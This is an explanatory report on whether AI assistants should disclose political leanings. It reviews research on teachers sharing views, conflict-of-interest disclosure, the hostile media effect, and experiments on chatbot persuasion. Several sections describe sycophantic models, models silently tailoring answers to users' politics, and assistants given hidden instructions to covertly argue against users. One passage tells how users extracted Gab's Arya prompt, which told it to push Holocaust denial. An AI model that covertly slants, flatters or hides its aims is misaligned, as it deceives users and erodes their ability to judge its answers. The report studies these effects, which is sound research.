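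The larger study is Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy's *The Political Classroom* (2015). McAvoy (2017), in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, reports that 79 per cent of the 518 students she and Hess surveyed thought it fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions in class. In interviews, students who approved of sharing also felt strongly that teachers should not push their views. About half of 35 teachers worried that students would simply adopt a view once they heard it. Students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher was sharing opinions at all. Hess and McAvoy attribute some of this confusion to "political seepage", as when an economics teacher remarks in passing, probably believing it to be a fact, that anyone who denies the economy has improved under Obama doesn't know what they are talking about.

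Hess and McAvoy also found that students who mostly heard lectures were more eager to know their teacher's opinions than students in discussion-heavy classes. McAvoy suggests that an opinion livens up a lecture, while students who run their own discussion care less about what the teacher thinks. Heterodox Academy reports that the pair also found students in the classes with the best discussions more often stressed considering other points of view before deciding. Hess and McAvoy want teachers to judge each case by their aims, the evidence and the class in front of them, rather than follow a single rule. Many teachers prefer to keep their views to themselves anyway. The twelve teachers interviewed for *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* generally rejected Kelly's advice, partly because nothing guaranteed the tolerant atmosphere it requires.

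### How far an assistant resembles a teacher

An assistant that aims at neutrality but reports one side's claim as settled is doing something close to political seepage. The public may also react to assistants much as it does to teachers. In *Americans' Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools*, Torres (2026) used a survey experiment with 537 Americans to test reactions to a teacher who told a class how he had voted. Democrats and Republicans were about one and a half times as likely to object when he had backed the other party's candidate. A company whose assistant discloses a view can expect complaints that are really about which view it disclosed.

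Some reasons for teachers to keep their views to themselves apply less to AI assistants. *The paradox of partisanship* argues that public school teachers should avoid partisan stands because they serve a diverse public, are supposed to educate rather than indoctrinate, and hold power over students and parents. An AI company is not a public service, and an adult can end a conversation with an assistant without risking a bad grade.

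Other differences between teachers and assistants are reasons for an assistant to withhold its opinion. McAvoy imagines a teacher who wears a Hillary Clinton badge to school. If colleagues wear different badges, hers is one message among many, but if every teacher wears the same one, the school itself appears to have taken a side. A widely used assistant that states an opinion resembles the second school. Its users also have no classmates who might disagree. McAvoy describes a Mr Ford, whose students had spent two weeks on gun laws before one of them asked for his opinion, and she thinks it unlikely that his answer would have swayed them. But someone who opens a chat about assisted dying may hear the assistant's opinion before any other. An assistant could follow Ford's order by setting out the arguments first and giving its view only when the user asks.

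Committed impartiality also assumes that the teacher has one view to disclose. A teacher who told Republican students one thing and Democratic students another would be lying to at least one group. An assistant whose stated views shift with its audience has the same problem, even if the shift is unintended.

### A perspective the user picks

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, would avoid the problem by letting users choose the assistant's perspective. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he imagines someone asking whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. An assistant that knows from earlier chats that the user supports trans inclusion might give the best case against restrictions without disclosing that it tailored the answer. The user would agree and never hear about the European countries with stricter guidelines. Hall wants the assistant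 to offer a chosen lens instead, meaning a perspective the user explicitly requests, such as LGBTQ+ rights or conservative social values.

Hall's prototype gives a neutral answer first and then a menu of ideological ones. He also sketches versions in which the assistant invites the user to hear a particular viewpoint, shows several viewpoints side by side, or has the user pick one in advance from a marketplace. The invitation is the least intrusive, but users may ignore it. Side-by-side answers take longer to read, and someone must still choose which to show. Users can easily forget a choice they made in advance. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, suggests that political groups could help write the viewpoints offered in their name, so that none of them is caricatured.

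A chosen lens doesn't require the model to have a view of its own, so it avoids the question of whose perspective the user is getting. It also fits US government guidance, quoted by Hall, that developers should not build partisan judgements into a model unless the user prompts them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". OpenAI has a similar rule that users can change the assistant's objectivity by explicit instruction, but it should not drift "based on vibes".

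AI assistants already shift their answers towards users' politics. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave eight models short biographies of imaginary users, all eight moved towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, while race, gender, age and education had little effect. So the models responded mainly to users' stated politics, at least in single exchanges. The study did not test what an assistant with months of memory would infer.

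It can be hard to tell whether something a user says is an instruction or just background. Törnberg and Schimmel's conservative asker wanted "your view", which could mean the model's own opinion or a conservative one. A model that assumes the second without saying so has chosen the perspective itself. It could instead ask which the user meant, or say in its first line that it is answering from a conservative perspective. Either way, a Republican who wanted an outside opinion could still get one.

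A lens should change the values an answer starts from, not the facts it reports. On assisted dying, a religious conservative and a libertarian may weigh the risk of a wrong prognosis differently, but both should be given the same error rate. Choosing which lenses to offer is also political. One reader of Hall's essay asked why his app had no Green or social democratic lens.

### Assistants with a declared politics

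Some developers disclose a product's perspective in its name. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent a few hundred dollars training a version of an OpenAI model to give right-wing answers, and called it RightWingGPT. He later helped to build DepolarizingGPT, which gives every question a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and an answer meant to combine the two. Other products take their perspective from a religion.

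Users can hardly miss a declared leaning, and those who choose such a product have in effect chosen its perspective for every conversation. But the name shows only the general direction of the product's views. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched a chatbot called Arya in 2024. Its hidden instructions, which users soon got it to reveal, told it to treat the Holocaust narrative as exaggerated and climate change as a scam. Users who expected conservative opinions on tax or immigration had no reason to expect false history as well. In a useful label, the company would state which values the product favours and promise that its facts are the same as everyone else's, a promise outsiders could test.

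A company's branding can also understate its model's political lean. xAI presents Grok as truth-seeking rather than right-wing, although Grok was the only model in the Swedish study to depart from the political middle.

### Objections to disclosure

Dhillon, who favours committed impartiality, admits that it can slide into exclusive partiality, and the teacher who called Republicans evil had been open about his views. Advisers may even feel freer to slant their advice after a disclosure. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who profited from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to reveal this interest. A model has no guilt that disclosure could relieve, but a company that has announced its model's lean might put less effort into correcting it. Kelly answers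 that stating a view never cancels the duty to give rival views a fair hearing. Testers can check whether an assistant fails in that duty by seeing whether it makes a weaker case for the opposing view when it states its own than when it doesn't.

People might also ignore what a company discloses. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network, 98 per cent missed a clause in its terms that required them to give up their first-born child. Most users will also miss what a long behaviour document says, though journalists and researchers can read it on their behalf. Users are more likely to notice a sentence inside the answer, and a menu requires them to do something. But they would soon stop noticing a warning attached to every answer, so an assistant should probably save it for contested value questions and name the value that decided the matter.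 Experiments have also tested whether readers who notice a disclosure trust the answer less.

The most serious worry is that people will sort themselves into partisan assistants as they once did into partisan newspapers. Hall asks whether a marketplace of viewpoints would leave users in echo chambers, but does not settle the question. His research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer is somewhat reassuring. Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but both liked neutral answers best. That is a reason to give everyone the same neutral answer first, as Hall's prototype does. The finding is less reassuring about separate products, because they attract the people who least want a neutral answer. Silent adaptation can also divide people, and it is harder to notice because two neighbours may think they are consulting the same source. With a menu, a conservative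 can at least open the progressive answer and see what the neighbours are reading, but may choose not to.

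## Whether disclosure makes people trust a source or discount it

Supporters of disclosure expect people to trust a source more for being open and to correct for the bias it admits. Latvala (2023), in a paper written for journalists, describes the first expectation as the working theory behind newsroom transparency, which holds that audiences will trust news more if they see how it is made. Rosen hoped for both benefits when he asked reporters to disclose their perspective.

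Disclosure can give people a reason to discount a source and also lead them to trust it more. In the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain imagines a doctor who tells a patient that the maker of the drug she is prescribing also funds her research. The patient now has a reason to doubt the prescription. But he may also think that she is unusually honest, or that her research makes her an expert on the drug, and so give her advice more weight than before, leaving any bias uncorrected.

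Researchers need more than one measure to find out what a disclosure does. Trust as an attitude is what people say about a source in a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as how closely they follow its advice. Neither shows whether the trust is deserved, which depends on how reliable the source is. Readers make a mistake when they accept a slanted answer, but also when a disclosure leads them to dismiss an accurate one.

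### Coin jars and house prices

The dissertation includes the coin-jar experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published under the same title. They recruited 147 students and made some of them estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, earned more for accurate guesses, and saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

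Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of the estimators they advised saw a note about this in large bold type, directly under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What advisers were paid for | Average suggestion | Average estimate | Average error of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
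| High estimates (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure added $4 to the advisers' suggestions. If estimators had fully corrected for this, their average estimate would not have changed. It rose by $1.33, which could be due to chance, but their errors grew significantly. Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the higher suggestions. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing), and they may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

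The experiment had a flaw. Most people underestimated the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it ended up less accurate. The same researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who profited from high estimates suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. They earned 87 cents a house with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

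Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount a source's advice, such as professional investors who deal with the same conflicts of interest every day. He expects it to fail with people who seldom buy a house or need a doctor. Someone who asks an AI assistant about assisted dying once in their life is more like the occasional house buyer.

The results for advisers apply to AI only loosely, since a model earns no commission. The results for listeners are more relevant, and Cain describes another experiment that tests listeners alone. He and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students also read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the figures they saw, and the warnings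 made no significant difference.

### Attempts to repeat or limit the finding

In a direct replication of the house-price experiment, advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. There was little or no change in how much listeners discounted the advice or how accurate they were, although the combined data from the two experiments still showed that disclosure cost listeners money. In another experiment, on financial advice, advisers did not exaggerate more after disclosure, and disclosure hurt the adviser, not the client.

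Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce advisers' bias when listeners learn how good earlier advice was or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and object that the experiments made lying unrealistically obvious, because advisers knew a narrow range for the true value and often gave figures outside it. Real advisers can usually claim, often sincerely, that they believed what they said. A slanted answer about abortion is even easier to defend, since each argument in it may be good and the slant may lie in what was left out.

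Reputation may not prevent biased advice either. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers with a reputation to protect gave little biased advice until the experimenters introduced disclosure, and then began to slant their advice in a way that clients found hard to detect. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure could increase or reduce bias by reminding advisers of whatever norm they associated with the setting, whether that was putting clients first or looking after themselves.

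Disclosure can also lower trust in a source while increasing reliance on it. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's interest could trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Refusing might look like accusing the adviser or denying them a reward. Cain and Banker note that the pressure eases when people can leave quietly. It should therefore be weak with an AI assistant, because a user can close the conversation without offending anyone.

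Disclosure sometimes raises trust for a poor reason. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers trusted a blogger more, and rated the blogger's recommendation more highly, when the post disclosed a conflict of interest. Readers seem to have taken the disclosure as a sign of expertise, and the effect weakened when they stopped to think about the disclosure. An assistant that opens by stating its values might likewise gain credibility without being more accurate.

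### Newsrooms that show their work

Most news experiments have tested a different kind of disclosure, in which journalists explain how they reported a story but do not disclose their politics, with modest results. In two online experiments with 2,262 people, reported in *The more, the better?*, these explanations did not change how credible readers found newspaper articles. Readers' existing scepticism about the media mattered more. Koliska (2022), in *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online*, concludes from the first of two experiments that transparency in its current form may not increase trust.

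Readers may overlook the explanations. Researchers ran three experiments on a box that told readers why and how journalists had covered a story. The box improved credibility only in the second experiment, which used a more prominent version and real readers of *USA Today* and the *Tennessean*. A less prominent version on three other newspapers' sites had no effect. At least one other experiment found that fuller information about a story and its author raised credibility among readers of all political views. Still, these results are weak support for Rosen's belief that openness wins trust.

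Disclosing journalists' politics is a closer parallel to an assistant that states its lean. PsyPost's *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds* reports on three online experiments in which researchers told participants about the collective political leanings of an outlet's journalists, a form of transparency the article describes as rarely examined.

Researchers have paid more attention to how readers react when a newspaper says it used AI. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a one-line notice did not reduce trust, but a detailed one did, even though about two-thirds of participants said they preferred detail. Both notices led readers to check sources more often. Trust scores are therefore not enough to judge the detailed notice, because checking sources protects readers better than feeling confident does.

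### Why both sides think a neutral report is biased

A source that aims at neutrality can also lose trust, because partisans on both sides of a dispute tend to see the same report as biased against them. This tendency is called the hostile media effect. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) demonstrated it with 144 Stanford students, who watched 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as impartial, pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students rated it 6.7.

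Vallone and his colleagues found evidence of two reasons why partisans see bias against their side. Partisans believe that the facts favour their side, so they think a report that treats both sides equally is inaccurate. They also remember the same coverage differently. Pro-Israeli students recalled that 57 per cent of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab students recalled 26 per cent. Students who knew more about the events saw more bias, so better-informed users might be harder to satisfy.

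The effect depends on strong feelings about the issue. Before the Beirut study, the same researchers showed supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan articles about the 1980 election after it was over, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. For the Beirut study, they recruited members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student groups. An assistant is therefore most likely to encounter the effect with committed users on the most heated issues, where its developer most wants to appear neutral.

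Complaints from both sides therefore do not show that an answer is balanced. Even students with mixed or neutral views rated the coverage at 3.8, on the anti-Israel side of the midpoint. The coverage may have leaned that way, and pro-Arab students would still have complained. Complaints do not show that an answer is slanted either, so a developer needs other evidence.

### Balanced, opinionated and agreeable assistants

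Partisans have approved of balanced answers from AI more than the research on news would suggest. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers about 20 disputed policies, including abortion and gun control. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "I agree that I approve of this answer".

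Approval averaged about 0.75 for answers that argued for the rater's own side and about 0.48 for answers that argued for the other side. Balanced answers, with a paragraph for each side, scored 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. So people approved only slightly less of an answer when it also presented their opponents' case, and they rated it almost as fair. Their ratings of whether they could trust the AI closely followed their approval.

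Some participants resisted balanced answers, which is not visible in the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Vallone and his colleagues had described the same complaint, that equal treatment is unfair when one side is right. The overall reaction may have been milder because Stray and colleagues did not recruit activists. Their participants also read only one answer on each issue, from an unnamed model, which is a limited basis for trust.

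Experiments with live conversations have produced conflicting results on how much users like balance. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps the environment. Those whose chatbot offered arguments on both sides or always agreed with them trusted it significantly more than those whose chatbot always disagreed. The trust questions included whether the advice seemed objective, which gave the balanced chatbot an advantage.

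In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussing their opinions trusted a deliberately "objective" assistant less than one with its ordinary behaviour (3.73 against 4.26) and were less satisfied with it. They also found it less respectful, so they may have disliked its manner more than its neutrality. Song's balanced chatbot first said that it understood the user's point and gave an argument for that point. A developer could probably avoid some of the loss of trust by having the assistant show that it has understood the user before it presents the other side.

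Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also increases trust. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50 per cent more often than human judges did, and users consistently trusted them more. A developer that trained a model to maximise reported trust would therefore risk training it to agree with everyone.

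Greater trust in a chatbot did not mean that it had more influence. In Song's experiment, participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, but 59 per cent of its users changed their stated position, compared with 31 per cent of those who talked to the balanced one. Participants often credited the disagreeing chatbot with strong reasoning. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found that people trusted the objective assistant less, but how often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly.

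None of these experiments included an assistant that refused to answer. The closest evidence is in written comments that Stray and colleagues collected. In those comments, people praised one-sided answers more often than default ones for engaging with a controversial topic instead of refusing.

### Whether users notice a lean

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports that most users of a chatbot that gave voting advice thought it was balanced. About 10 per cent thought it presented some parties somewhat more positively, and 1.6 per cent thought it strongly favoured some parties. The users who thought it balanced may have been right, but they had done little to check. Interviewees took the chatbot's recommendations at face value until someone reminded them that it could be wrong.

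People can also mistake agreement for objectivity. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7 per cent of people who used a sycophantic model described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased, as did 8 per cent of those who used a non-sycophantic model. The difference could easily be chance. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of people solving technical problems, found that users mostly failed to notice which chatbot was sycophantic. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had corrected a mistaken belief that the participant still held.

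Direct questions produce a very different result. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people to rate how sycophantic a chatbot was, and the average ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by more than two standard deviations, a very large gap for a psychology experiment. People can evidently recognise strong flattery when a questionnaire draws their attention to it. A political lean is probably harder to spot, because users would have to know which arguments are missing.

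Users may also create some of the agreement themselves. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers to political questions more than answers to other questions. People often worded political questions to fit what they already believed and got answers they liked, even though the chatbot did not seem to have information about their politics.

### What happens when users learn of a lean

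*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people discount a biased assistant. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about a subject such as rent control or trade deficits, and had ChatGPT try to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

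The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. People who saw it wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped listening. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so measuring trust alone would have missed most of the warning's effect.

Participants who discounted ChatGPT's arguments because of the warning were probably wrong to do so. The arguments were truthful and supported a view that most economists share, and the warning gave no evidence that ChatGPT's economics was slanted. Those who resisted the arguments held on to beliefs that DiGiuseppe and Robison classed as misconceptions. Similarly, if a company disclosed that its model leans left, conservative users might reject the model's accurate statements about vaccines or crime along with its opinions.

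Another group read that AI models can be biased, with no direction given, and that developers try to correct this. The warnings about the opposing party reduced persuasion significantly more than this notice did. That makes sense, since a reader who does not know the direction of a bias cannot correct for it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also tested a general warning before a persuasive conversation. In one of its experiments, some participants also learned the model's specific motives, which is closer to disclosing a perspective.

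In all these cases the warning came from researchers. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an assistant that states its own view. In the study, 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and took a clear position. Participants were less satisfied when the chatbot defied expectations, either by sharing their party but disagreeing with them or by belonging to the other party but agreeing. People may therefore react to a disclosed view partly according to whether it fits the party label. But the researchers assigned the chatbot's party and opinion, and every participant talked to a partisan, so we cannot tell from the results whether people would have trusted a neutral assistant more.

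### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares a balanced assistant with one that honestly states its own view on a contested value question, and measures both what users say about each assistant and how much they rely on it. Song's opinionated chatbots either agreed or disagreed with the user, so their positions depended on the user's. Stray and colleagues tested one-sided answers without any disclosure. In a footnote, they suggest that an AI openly aligned with one view might still win broad trust, as some mediators with ties to one side of a conflict do, but they leave the question to future research.

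A fair test would also need a group whose assistant has the same lean but does not disclose it. Without that group, researchers could not tell whether people were reacting to the lean or to its disclosure.

Deciding how much users ought to discount the answer would be harder. The coin jars had a true value, so Cain and his colleagues could measure each estimator's error. Researchers have no such value for whether assisted dying should be legal. They could still check the factual parts of an answer, such as how often doctors misjudge how long a patient has left. They could then test whether users who know the assistant's lean still believe the accurate figures and also look for the arguments it left out.

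## How hidden and open leanings change opinions

In early experiments, chatbots' hidden political leanings seemed to have a strong effect on people's opinions. Later experiments, which tested more people under more ordinary conditions, suggest that the effect depends mainly on whether someone has told the model to persuade and how often the subject comes up.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 935 American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a language model during the 2024 presidential campaign. Nobody had told the models to campaign, but their answers favoured Biden, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Trump supporters tended to become less committed to him when the answers favoured Biden only subtly. This last pattern is a correlation, so other differences between the conversations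 could explain it.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a hidden instruction that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services and asked the chatbot for feedback. Democrats with the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points. In another task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and their opinions usually moved toward the chatbot's leaning.

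People who noticed the bias were swayed no less than those who didn't, and people who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. But the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the bias or knew about AI, so neither result shows what would happen if a developer told users about an assistant's lean.

### Warnings and labels

Later researchers assigned warnings at random and found that they reduced persuasion. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party, the share who completely reversed their view after talking to it fell from 34 to 22 per cent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which a model argued against most participants' views on housing or another political question. Some participants first read that language models can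 be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side. Their opinions changed about half as much as those of people who saw no warning.

Some participants also learned which side the model would argue. This made no detectable difference, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's earlier study, a notice that didn't name the direction of the bias worked less well than warnings that did. This may be because their notice reassured readers that developers try to correct bias, whereas the general warning in the later study mentioned manipulation.

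Telling people that a message comes from an AI does much less. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read persuasive messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most readers believed the label. Thinking that a message comes from an AI may even make people less cautious. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) describes experiments in which participants were more receptive to the opposing side's case when they thought it came from an AI. A useful disclosure therefore has to tell people about the aim or the lean, since they do not treat AI authorship as a reason for caution.

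### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject of the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups.

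For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their position on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

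| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming the policy, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in users' sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

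The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The interval for the open conversation runs from about 17 to 25 points.

The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. Five weeks in, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Still, 40 per cent never saw a mention. But even people who did receive the covert arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. Users whose habits offered the most openings for the arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not move further.

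The covert campaign also led users to rate the assistant as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their trust in it did not fall.

### Why the 21 points do not measure disclosure

In the study's open conversation, the chatbot was obviously trying to persuade. The researchers had told it to change people's minds, and it took whichever side the participant rejected and kept to that subject throughout. An assistant that discloses a view on assisted dying would give everyone the same view, add the best case against it and return to the user's questions. The study did not test an assistant like that, so these results do not show that a hidden lean is harmless and an open opinion dangerous.

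The two treatments also differed in much more than secrecy. The hidden one consisted of occasional remarks spread over weeks, while the open one was a sustained argument just before the final questions. The 20-point gap shows how much difference a sustained argument makes, but not what would have happened if the same argument had been hidden.

The covert treatment is weak evidence about what happens when someone asks a direct question and gets a slanted answer. Velez and colleagues ran a more relevant pilot experiment on the same platform. They paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with an assistant, and randomly assigned each person to a version with one of two hidden instructions. One version was told to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms, and the other was told to give a balanced account. A week or so later, the two groups' attitudes differed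 by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income. The gap was 0.10 three weeks after that, and undetectable by the end of the study. A belief about the evidence recovered more slowly. For about eight weeks, people who had used the slanted assistant remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

The researchers had not registered this pilot in advance, and they told the model to slant its answers, so the slant was stronger than most accidental ones. The pilot still shows that a hidden slant can matter when the user raises the subject.

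### Leans that nobody intended

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the more ordinary case of a model whose lean has been measured but which has no instruction to argue for it. For gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, they picked the models that leaned furthest left and right on that issue. Then 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with a model for three minutes each. The researchers told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

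The natural conversations moved people 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Instructing the model to argue added 10.6 points towards its side. A model can therefore lean noticeably in tests and still have little influence on the people who talk to it, at least in a short conversation about a familiar issue.

*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a study by Yale researchers, people's social and political opinions shifted after they read chatbots' summaries of historical events, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) stresses that nobody had designed the summaries to change minds. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues,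 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the subject around particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those who used a neutral one.

What people already knew may explain the difference. Most Americans have heard both sides of the gun control debate many times, but a summary of a historical event may be the only account a reader ever sees. If so, an accidental lean matters most on unfamiliar subjects, where users are also least able to notice it.

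### What a model can do when told to persuade

Models are now very good at deliberate persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes six-minute conversations that moved American voters, including some with strong party loyalties, nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

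Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the hardest test so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had people in Britain discuss a policy with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and had weeks to prepare. The debaters raised agreement with their side by 8.3 points, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching did not close the gap, even though the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

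When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its messages normally averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. With the limits, it made about 12. Across all the groups, making more claims was associated with more persuasion. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

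The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while the fundraisers raised it by less than 7p. Among participants the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

If the number of claims persuades people, an answer that gives each side equal space can still favour one. For example, the case for assisted dying might contain six facts about laws and suffering, while the case against it explains a single principle at the same length. This is an inference, because the experiment only tested conversations in which the model argued for one side.

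### The argument from scale

Because a popular model answers so many people, even a tiny lean could change the result of a close vote or make opinions more alike. Switching to another company's model may not help much. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts without changing their meaning. The models shifted the opinions in the posts anyway, and different families mostly shifted them in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism.

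Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At every step, it becomes a weighted average of the person's original opinion and the edited opinions of the people they follow. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the position it pulls everyone towards and *m* is the share of the original opinion it keeps. If *m* is 0.9 and *ν* is 0.6, an opinion of 0.2 becomes 0.24 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.87. The two people now appear closer in opinion than they are, which is how a shared lean could make public opinion more uniform.

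If everyone gives their original opinion the same weight, *λ*, and influence is evenly spread, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's initial bias multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

With *λ* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.9, this comes to about 1.9, so the network nearly doubles the bias. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60 per cent of users letting an AI edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. These figures depend on the assumption that people adjust towards whatever they read, but real people also ignore posts, argue with them and get information elsewhere.

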